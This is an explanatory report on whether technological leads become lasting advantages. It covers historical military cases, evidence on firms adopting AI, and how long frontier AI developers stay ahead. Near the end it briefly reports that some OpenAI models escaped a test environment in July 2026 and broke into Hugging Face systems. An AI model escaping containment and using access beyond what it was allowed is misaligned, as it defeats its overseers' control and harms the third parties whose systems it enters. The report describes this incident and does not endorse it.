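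Carrier warfare is both. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to the battleship, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Most countries never tried, and instead allied themselves with the United States or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten a carrier. A leader may therefore lose part of its advantage to a cheaper countermeasure even if nobody can copy its innovation.

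Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz judged the flexibility of terrorist groups by their age, while critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size would be a better guide. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about military culture risk being circular, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.

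### Why advanced weapons have become harder to copy

Horowitz mainly considers whether a force can pay for an innovation and use it. In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2018) ask whether a rival can build the weapon. International relations scholars have generally assumed that rising states have Gerschenkron's latecomer's advantage in weapons, and that globalisation has increased it. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that they are now harder to copy, despite globalisation and better communications.

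Complexity grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred in 4,950. An American F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts. Most interactions don't matter, but engineers have to find the ones that do, such as engine heat making a stealthy aircraft visible to infrared sensors.

Much of what engineers learn while solving such problems is never written down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A spy who steals the blueprints may get the solution without the experience needed to build or repair it.

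Gilli and Gilli's two main cases are a century apart. In their account, Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, whereas China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite having far better access to foreign technology than Germany had. They told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that complexity has greatly reduced the value of industrial espionage and reverse engineering.

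Robert Farley replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many important weapons, such as missiles, are easier to master than a stealth fighter. He added that governments restrict the spread of weapons through treaties, export controls and patents. They would hardly need anti-proliferation treaties if technical difficulty were enough to stop weapons spreading. Countries can also buy weapons they cannot copy. These objections limit the argument to the most complex weapons. Even for those, the evidence on China stops in 2018. China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers, though outsiders cannot easily tell how it compares with its American rivals.

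### HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first ship of the type entered service almost three years later.

The new ship also made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of them than Germany did. Suppose Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany had 20, so Germany needed another 20 to draw level. If a new type makes all the old ships worthless, and Britain has built one of the new type, Germany needs only one to draw level. In reality, pre-dreadnoughts kept some value, but Horowitz finds that the change helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace.

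By 1909 the First Lord of the Admiralty, Reginald McKenna, was warning colleagues that unless Britain built eight more dreadnoughts, its lead over Germany could shrink to 16 against 13 by 1911, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*. The government ordered all eight. Britain was still well ahead in dreadnoughts when it entered the First World War, but because of its shipyards and willingness to spend, with very little due to its three-year head start.

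Britain may have been right to build HMS Dreadnought. The United States and Japan were already planning battleships armed mainly with heavy guns, so Britain's old fleet was going to lose much of its value anyway. The Admiralty was like a firm that replaces its own product before a newcomer does.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During those four years, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its control over eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded with an airlift, and Stalin lifted the blockade after almost eleven months.

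The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and few aircraft that could carry them. The bombs might have destroyed several Soviet cities without stopping the Red Army from occupying western Europe.

American leaders were also unwilling to use the bomb to get most of what they wanted. Few people would have believed a threat to kill hundreds of thousands of civilians over an election in Poland. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, but President Truman never made such a threat.

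Thomas Schelling later distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which aims to make it act. The American nuclear monopoly probably worked better for deterrence. It may have discouraged Stalin from attacking the aircraft supplying Berlin, though nobody can be sure he would otherwise have done so. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more successful than other states at compelling opponents through threats. Other scholars disagree, arguing that the side with the larger arsenal tends to prevail in a crisis.

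American intelligence expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did: in the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. Historians often estimate that this espionage saved a year or two. The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists and a government prepared to spend almost anything, and its hurried programme exposed workers to dangerous radiation. This fits Horowitz's theory, in which nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little change in the armed forces. Many states that could have built the bomb chose instead to rely on an alliance with the United States.

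### Colonial conquest

European colonial conquest is the best evidence that a technological gap can be decisive. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third, according to the American think tank CNAS (2021). By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land, though a figure that high must include former colonies such as the United States.

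At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 of its own men. The historian Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that other technologies also helped Europeans conquer territory. Quinine protected them from malaria, steamboats carried them up rivers, and telegraphs connected them with their governments. Before the mid-nineteenth century, Europeans in tropical Africa had mostly stayed near the coast because disease killed so many of those who went inland. Headrick thought technology mattered largely because it made conquest cheap enough for governments to attempt.

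Technology explains less about earlier conquests. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the large Asian states between 1500 and 1800, and depended on local allies and the tolerance of local rulers. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies fought alongside Cortés in Mexico, where smallpox killed a large part of the population. The East India Company conquered India with armies of mostly Indian soldiers, often against opponents with comparable guns. Its ability to raise money and the divisions among its enemies may have mattered more than its weapons.

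Even in the late nineteenth century, a military advantage depended heavily on whether the other side could get modern weapons. In 1896 an Ethiopian army with large numbers of imported rifles destroyed an Italian force at Adwa, and Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years. European governments had seen this danger and agreed in 1890 to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of Africa. Horowitz makes a similar point about the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it. When both sides had it in the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire helped to produce a stalemate.

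In Africa, the gap was large because whole economies differed. A ruler could buy rifles if a trader would sell them, but could not quickly acquire the factories that made them. The invaders were also willing to kill on a scale that American leaders would not threaten in peacetime after 1945.

### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait after more than five weeks of bombing and about a hundred hours of ground fighting. The political scientist Stephen Biddle calculated in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its quick 1967 victory. Many observers concluded that precision weapons and new sensors had transformed war.

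Biddle thought that technology alone could not explain such low losses, because some American Marines also lost few men while fighting in 1960s tanks and thinly armoured vehicles. Skill alone could not explain them either, because skilled armies had lost far more men in earlier victories over less skilled ones. He argued that losses were so low because technology and skill each multiplied the other's effect.

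He illustrated this with the tank battle of 73 Easting. Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and had not posted sentries far enough forward to give warning. The piles offered little protection against modern shells and showed American gunners where to aim. The Americans had thermal sights that let them see through a sandstorm, so they could exploit these mistakes before the Iraqis could respond. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply when either the Iraqis prepared their positions properly or the Americans lacked their most advanced equipment.

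If Biddle is right, the same weapons would have given less of an advantage against a better-trained enemy. Defenders of air power object that he gives too little credit to the bombing, which had destroyed much of Iraq's equipment and exhausted its soldiers before the ground attack. These causes are hard to separate in a single war. Whatever its cause, the victory freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

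### What made some leads decisive

| Case | Gap between the two sides | How quickly rivals copied the technology | Willingness to use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Small, and Britain's old fleet lost its value | About three years | Never tested during the head start | Germany gained ground, then Britain outspent it |
| Nuclear monopoly | Huge per weapon, but few weapons | Four years | Very low after 1945 | Little success in compelling the Soviet Union |
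| Conquest of Africa | Large, in weapons and in industry | Slow, and Europeans restricted sales | High | Decades of colonial rule |
| Gulf War | Large, in weapons and in skill | Slow for the most advanced systems | High, for a limited aim | A one-sided victory but no change of regime |

The size of a technical lead is, by itself, a poor predictor of lasting power over other states. The atomic bomb was far ahead of any rival weapon in 1945, but it gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. In Africa and Kuwait, the side with better weapons also had other strengths, such as industry, money or training, that took its opponents much longer to acquire than the weapons.

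A state that leads in a technology has only until its rivals copy it to turn that lead into more lasting power. The four-year American nuclear monopoly might have been long enough if the United States had been ready to fight a war to prevent a Soviet bomb. European states did use their lead in this way, by taking territory and then controlling who could buy weapons there. A temporary lead may therefore be decisive if its holder is willing to act before rivals catch up. Rivals may fear even a short lead for this reason, because they cannot be sure that the next holder will be as restrained as Truman.

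These are a few well-known episodes, and scholars chose several of them because the outcome was striking. They are better evidence of which conditions mattered than of how often leads become decisive.

When Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018, he thought the technology would spread more slowly, favouring the leaders, if the computers were expensive, and faster if military systems relied on commercial research. Both conditions now apply, since training the best models costs far more than it did then and companies do most of the work. A finished model also lacks one of the protections that Gilli and Gilli found in stealth fighters, because a spy can copy it. The spy's government would still need enough computers to run the model and people who knew how to use it.

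## Do organisations that use AI now outperform those that do not?

Firms that use AI tend to grow faster than firms that don't, but many of them would have grown faster anyway. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of about 28,500 American factories and found that larger and more systematically managed ones were more likely to use AI by 2021. Similarly, at the software firm studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the first programmers to adopt AI were already submitting far more work than their colleagues.

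This selection bias can create a large gap between adopters and non-adopters even when AI has no effect. Suppose 100 strong firms grow by 10% a year and 100 weak ones by 2%, whether or not they use AI. If 80 of the strong firms and 20 of the weak ones adopt it, adopters grow by 8.4% a year on average and non-adopters by 3.6%. To guard against this, researchers can check whether adopters were already growing faster before they adopted, compare each firm with its own past, or, best of all, decide at random who gets AI.

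### Companies that hired AI specialists

*Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured how much American public companies invested in AI by looking for AI skills in their employees' résumés. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's AI investment between 2010 and 2018 was associated with 19.5% higher sales (a little over 2% a year), 18.1% higher employment and 22.3% higher market value.

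The companies that invested had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and the extra growth appeared two to three years after the investment. Babina and colleagues also looked for companies that had invested more for a reason unrelated to their prospects. Some had long hired graduates from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, which made it easier to recruit specialists once businesses began to want AI. Those companies invested more and then grew faster. Hiring from these universities might also have helped in other ways, but the universities' overall ranking and strength in computer science did not explain the result.

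The companies grew by bringing out more products. They did not become more efficient, since neither sales per worker nor total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) rose. The effect on growth was much stronger in companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Total sales of the public companies in those industries also rose, so the companies that invested in AI did not grow only by taking business from their listed rivals.

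In their slides for *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) report that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.87% among adopters, while productivity fell by 0.7% among non-adopters. They studied 2,600 American public companies between 2011 and 2021. But Babina and colleagues found no such gain in similar companies over much the same years, so the effect on productivity remains uncertain.

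Both studies mostly cover years when a company that wanted AI often had to hire specialists and build it, and a rival could not get the same thing by paying for a subscription.

### Factories that lost before they gained

Smaller and older businesses fared worse. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. It found that a plant one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity at first, even though plants chose whether to adopt AI and stronger plants were more likely to do so.

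A second method, which focuses on plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise on site, gives an initial loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues do not think such a large loss is typical. The estimate applies only to those plants, not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted AI anyway.

The losses came partly from disruption. Plants that used AI built up stocks of unfinished goods and bought more robots. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked well, which accounts for about half of their productivity loss.

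Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. These figures exclude businesses that had closed, so they may overstate the gains an adopter should have expected, as the early figures for market pioneers did. Early costs followed by later gains also occurred when factories electrified, although McElheran and colleagues cannot tell when the gains from AI began to exceed the costs.

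### What happens when researchers assign AI at random

Random assignment removes the selection problem, because strong firms are as likely to end up in one group as in the other. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group of them got an AI business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

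The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have acted on different parts of it.

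Among individual workers, AI often narrows gaps instead. In earlier research summarised by He and colleagues, less experienced workers gained the most in customer support and writing. This may be because experienced support workers already know the answers to most questions, and an AI tool can pass those answers on to beginners. But a shop owner has to judge which of several plausible suggestions suits her shop, and the assistant did not supply that judgement.

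Studies of programmers differ on whether experienced developers gain more from AI. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* describes research in which almost all the productivity gains went to experienced developers, but He et al. found similar gains for junior and senior engineers.

Knowing where to use AI can matter as much as having it. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning report an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. They told a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue.

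The revenue gains were largest among the most successful start-ups, so the 1.9 times figure is probably a poor guide to what a typical start-up gained. Suppose ten start-ups earn $10,000 each. If one raises its revenue to $100,000 and the other nine gain nothing, the group's total still rises from $100,000 to $190,000, or 1.9 times the original.

### More use and more code, but little more profit

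The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period ending 4 October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use it more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. Earlier Census figures are much lower but not comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

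Businesses that count as using AI may make only limited use of it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (October 2026) reported on a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey suggests that AI's effect on profits has not kept up with its use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks), compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit was also unchanged, at 37%.

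That 37% doesn't show whether profits from AI grew at companies that already had some, but the share of respondents who called AI's impact significant and credited it with at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%. Both figures rest on managers' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it has an interest in showing both that AI works and that most companies need help with it.

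Software development gives a closer view of the steps between more activity and more profit. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2.

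AI probably caused only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month, their main estimate was a rise to 1.46 times. Other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

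With the extra code, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code.

The gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. An established company with a lot of old code may therefore benefit less than a newcomer, much as the owner of a working steam-powered mill gained less from electric motors.

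*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Successive AI tools together led the developers to save 180% more code changes, but to work on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use).

Writing code is only one part of making software. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of writing code and 60 hours of reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the release takes 64 hours instead of 100, and the team can produce about 56% more releases. Even if the writing took no time, the increase would be only 67%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort in the later stages, so these limits are likely to persist until AI can do more of that work.

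They also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. If more apps share the same number of users, the average developer gains little from working faster, because competitors are faster too. These figures leave out software that companies make for themselves or for other businesses, where the results could be better.

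### Early access to the strongest cyber models

Most of this evidence concerns tools that many firms could buy. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave only selected organisations access to the full cyber capabilities of their strongest models, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Such models can find software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026 and announced that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. But the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so those organisations kept exclusive use of its advanced cyber capabilities even after the public release.

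It is hard to tell what firms gained from having a restricted model. The data from Demirer, He and McKinsey all end before September, and none compares firms that had such a model with firms that did not. A bank that finds flaws in its own systems before an attacker does is safer, but it doesn't win customers from other banks unless one of them suffers a breach. If the flaw is in a program that many companies use, fixing it also protects the bank's rivals.

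A security company could probably turn early access into sales more easily, by offering clients a service that its competitors cannot match. But it would not control how long this advantage lasted, because the developer could give a competitor access at any time, or another developer could release a similar model.

### Can a rival cancel the advantage by buying the same model?

A rival can usually buy the same AI tools, and competition then passes much of the benefit to customers. Suppose two couriers each spend $10 to deliver a parcel and charge $11. One uses AI to cut its cost to $9, and its profit rises from $1 a parcel to $2. When the other buys the same AI and cuts its cost too, competition may bring the price down to $10, so that each earns $1 again. A third courier without AI would still spend $10 a parcel and so earn nothing. In such a market, firms may need AI to stay in business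 even though it brings them no lasting advantage. This may be one reason McKinsey found more use of AI without more profit, though the tools may also have saved little so far.

However, a rival that buys the model does not get everything that makes it useful. The Kenyan owners who got the AI assistant all used the same one, and some did worse with it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a study of firms in France, which found that AI use made productivity growth more erratic, mainly among firms that bought their AI instead of developing it.

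In the start-up experiment, some firms earned more because they had learned how others organised their work around AI. Their advantage can disappear if competitors learn the same thing. A start-up can act on this knowledge quickly, but an old factory may have to accept a period of losses first. A competitor that has already been through such a period may therefore stay ahead for some time, even after both are using the same AI model.

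## How long do the companies that build the strongest AI stay ahead?

An organisation that uses AI can often catch up with a competitor by buying the same model, but a company that builds AI has to develop one that is at least as good. Several companies have done this repeatedly since 2023, so a lead in test scores has rarely lasted long. The company with the highest-scoring model has also not always had the fastest-growing sales.

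### Turnover at the top of the rankings

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has stayed at the top for 100 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

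Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because Epoch counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher by any amount. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead with a score of 126.5 against 126.2, although each score had a margin of error of several points.

The new leading model also often came from the same company as the old one. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times, but in a later list of record-setting models from Epoch AI, about half of the changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. OpenAI led that list for about 80% of the days between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took over. An earlier edition of the index had put Fable 5 slightly behind, so that change is uncertain. OpenAI's longest unbroken lead lasted seven months, from April to November 2025,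 while Google's two leads each lasted less than a month. OpenAI stayed ahead much as Samsung did in memory chips, by winning again with each new generation.

More recent rankings show three companies close together. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score on its index. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led a revised version of the index with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

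Which model ranks first depends on the test. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, and Mynavi News notes that the comparison omits nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 handed over to a substitute model. Still, a customer who cares about cost might reasonably prefer OpenAI's model even if it ranks second on other tests.

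### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so how far the best of these lag behind the frontier is a rough measure of how long a capability stays scarce. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025.

For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This counts an open-weight model as having caught up even when its score is slightly lower. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores suggests a similar lag, since it was 8 points and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is 8 points in about seven months. A leader is therefore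 clearly ahead of open-weight models for roughly four months, and they take six or seven months to match its score.

The lag was about the same in the summer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had in February. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

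These figures may understate the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers put more effort into doing well on the public ones.

### What a six-month lead amounts to

One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a company that is six months ahead is one and a half doublings ahead, so its model can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. When the rival's model can complete four-hour tasks, the leader's can complete eleven-hour tasks, approximately. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the pace of progress. If the length doubled every seven months, the leader's model could complete tasks only 1.8 times as long with the same six-month lead.

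A model that can do tasks 2.8 times as long is usually worth less than 2.8 times as much. Suppose a client has 100 jobs, each worth $100. Seventy would take a person up to four hours, twenty would take between four and eleven, and ten would take longer. The follower's model can do the first seventy, worth $7,000. The leader's can also do the next twenty, which brings its total to $9,000, about 1.3 times as much. The client may also be able to split some of the longer jobs into pieces that the follower's model can handle.

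In other cases, the models differ more in value than in ability. If only the leader's model can find a dangerous flaw in a bank's software, the follower's model is worthless for that purpose, even if it is only a few months behind.

### Revenue does not follow the rankings closely

In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus for a public share sale. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Of that, $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, more than twice its total revenue from 2023 through 2025.

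OpenAI had the top model on Epoch's index for almost all of that half-year, and Anthropic was usually second or third. The differences in score were small, and business customers may care about things the index measures poorly, such as how well a model works with their own code. Being close to the top seems to have been enough for Anthropic to grow very fast.

The press often reports developers' revenues as run rates, meaning the sales of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. The choice of period matters a great deal for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its second-quarter sales scale up to about $46 billion a year, but its first-half sales scale up to only $33 billion. Comparisons of Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates should therefore use figures for the same period.

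The source of a figure matters too. Anthropic is legally responsible for the quarterly figures in its prospectus, but the prospectus left the run rate blank. Other figures come from unnamed sources in the press. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* cites a Reuters report that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

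Profits are harder to judge than sales. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, mainly because notes that convert into its shares had become more valuable. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, about 8% of revenue and its first in at least six quarters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, which may be true of its recent operations, but even without the accounting charge it lost more than $8 billion over the half-year. He also says the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

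### How rivals catch up

Developers learn a lot from each other's publications. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, releasing a model shows its rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained the model. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than o1-preview on Epoch's index, though lower than the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in the meantime. DeepSeek also published an account of its training method, which other developers could then use.

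Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. By July 2026 Thinking Machines had released a model with about the same ECI score as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eleven months old. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed. Meta was about 12 ECI points behind the leader in April 2025 and about 6 behind a year later. It was also spending heavily on computers, so the new staff may explain only part of the improvement.

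A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, a technique known as distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is usually much cheaper than working out independently how to get such answers, but its model learns only what the answers reveal.

Leading developers can forbid distillation in their terms of service, but they still have to detect it among ordinary requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 has filters for distillation, as well as for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a request trips a filter, an older model answers instead. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, but independent testers saw it in about 8% of their tasks, mostly science questions. The filters therefore make the product worse for some honest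 customers.

Followers can also spend less, because training methods keep improving. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, with about a seventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models score almost the same. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Using a model of a given quality also gets cheaper, sometimes because the leading company undercuts its own earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well on Artificial Analysis's index and cost $1.01 a task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also charged 20% less per unit of text for its new top model than for the old one.

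Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. At that pace, if a frontier developer stopped improving the model it sells, people could run an equally good open model at home within about a year.

### What helps the leaders stay ahead

Only a handful of companies have kept up in this way, largely because training a frontier model is expensive. If two developers each spend $5 billion a year on training, the one with 100 million customers needs $50 a year from each customer to cover it, while the one with 10 million needs $500.

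In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but think that economies of scale, and the savings from using one model for many purposes, could concentrate the market in future. Their two main worries are that the market may tip towards a single company, and that a company which controls one part of the supply chain, such as cloud computing, may use it to gain an advantage in another.

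CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) finds meaningful concentration already among both model developers and suppliers of chips and data centres. It says future concentration is less certain, because most customers may be satisfied with cheap models that are "good enough". In that case, a developer could stay at the frontier and earn little from it. Chip companies are in a safer position because they have already made a lot of money from the AI boom and can sell to whichever developer is ahead.

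Anthropic's spending plans indicate how much computing power a leading developer now wants. Kahawatungu counts roughly $637 billion in contracts with seven named suppliers, and Mowshowitz pues the company's total commitments at about $800 billion. Even the lower figure is about 14 times Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue. Few newcomers could sign contracts on this scale. But the contracts could become a burden, because Anthropic would probably have to pay for much of the capacity even if its customers moved to a better or cheaper model. Google, one of its main suppliers, is also a competitor.

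Google also has the advantage that it can put its models into products billions of people already use, such as its search engine. This brings the models users but does not make them good. Llama 4 fell behind even though Meta also had billions of users.

Existing customers can also be an advantage. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. As customers build their software and working habits around Claude, they may become slower to leave. However, many programs let users choose between models from several developers, and a business can pay both Anthropic and OpenAI.

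A developer also learns from customers' requests where its model fails, which is part of the feedback loop Dafoe described. The loop is probably weaker for business customers, because their contracts often bar the developer from training on their data.

### Models the public cannot use

Public rankings miss some of the strongest models because developers release some models late and others not at all. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. It had the model for about a year and a half before any rival released one with a higher score, although rivals had unreleased models by then.

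When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected partners were already using it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that the model was already having a large effect, even though most people could not use it.

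Two months after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra filters. The public therefore got the model at the same time as the selected users, but without some of its capabilities. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at cybersecurity than any other model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent evaluators could not check this claim because they had no access to Mythos 5.

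OpenAI has also had models it did not intend to release. In July 2026 some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An internal research model not meant for release played the main part, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

Outsiders who see only public models can even be wrong about which of two companies is ahead. Suppose company A's public model is two weeks ahead of company B's. If A's best internal model is two months ahead of its public one, and B's is five months ahead, then B leads by about two and a half months.

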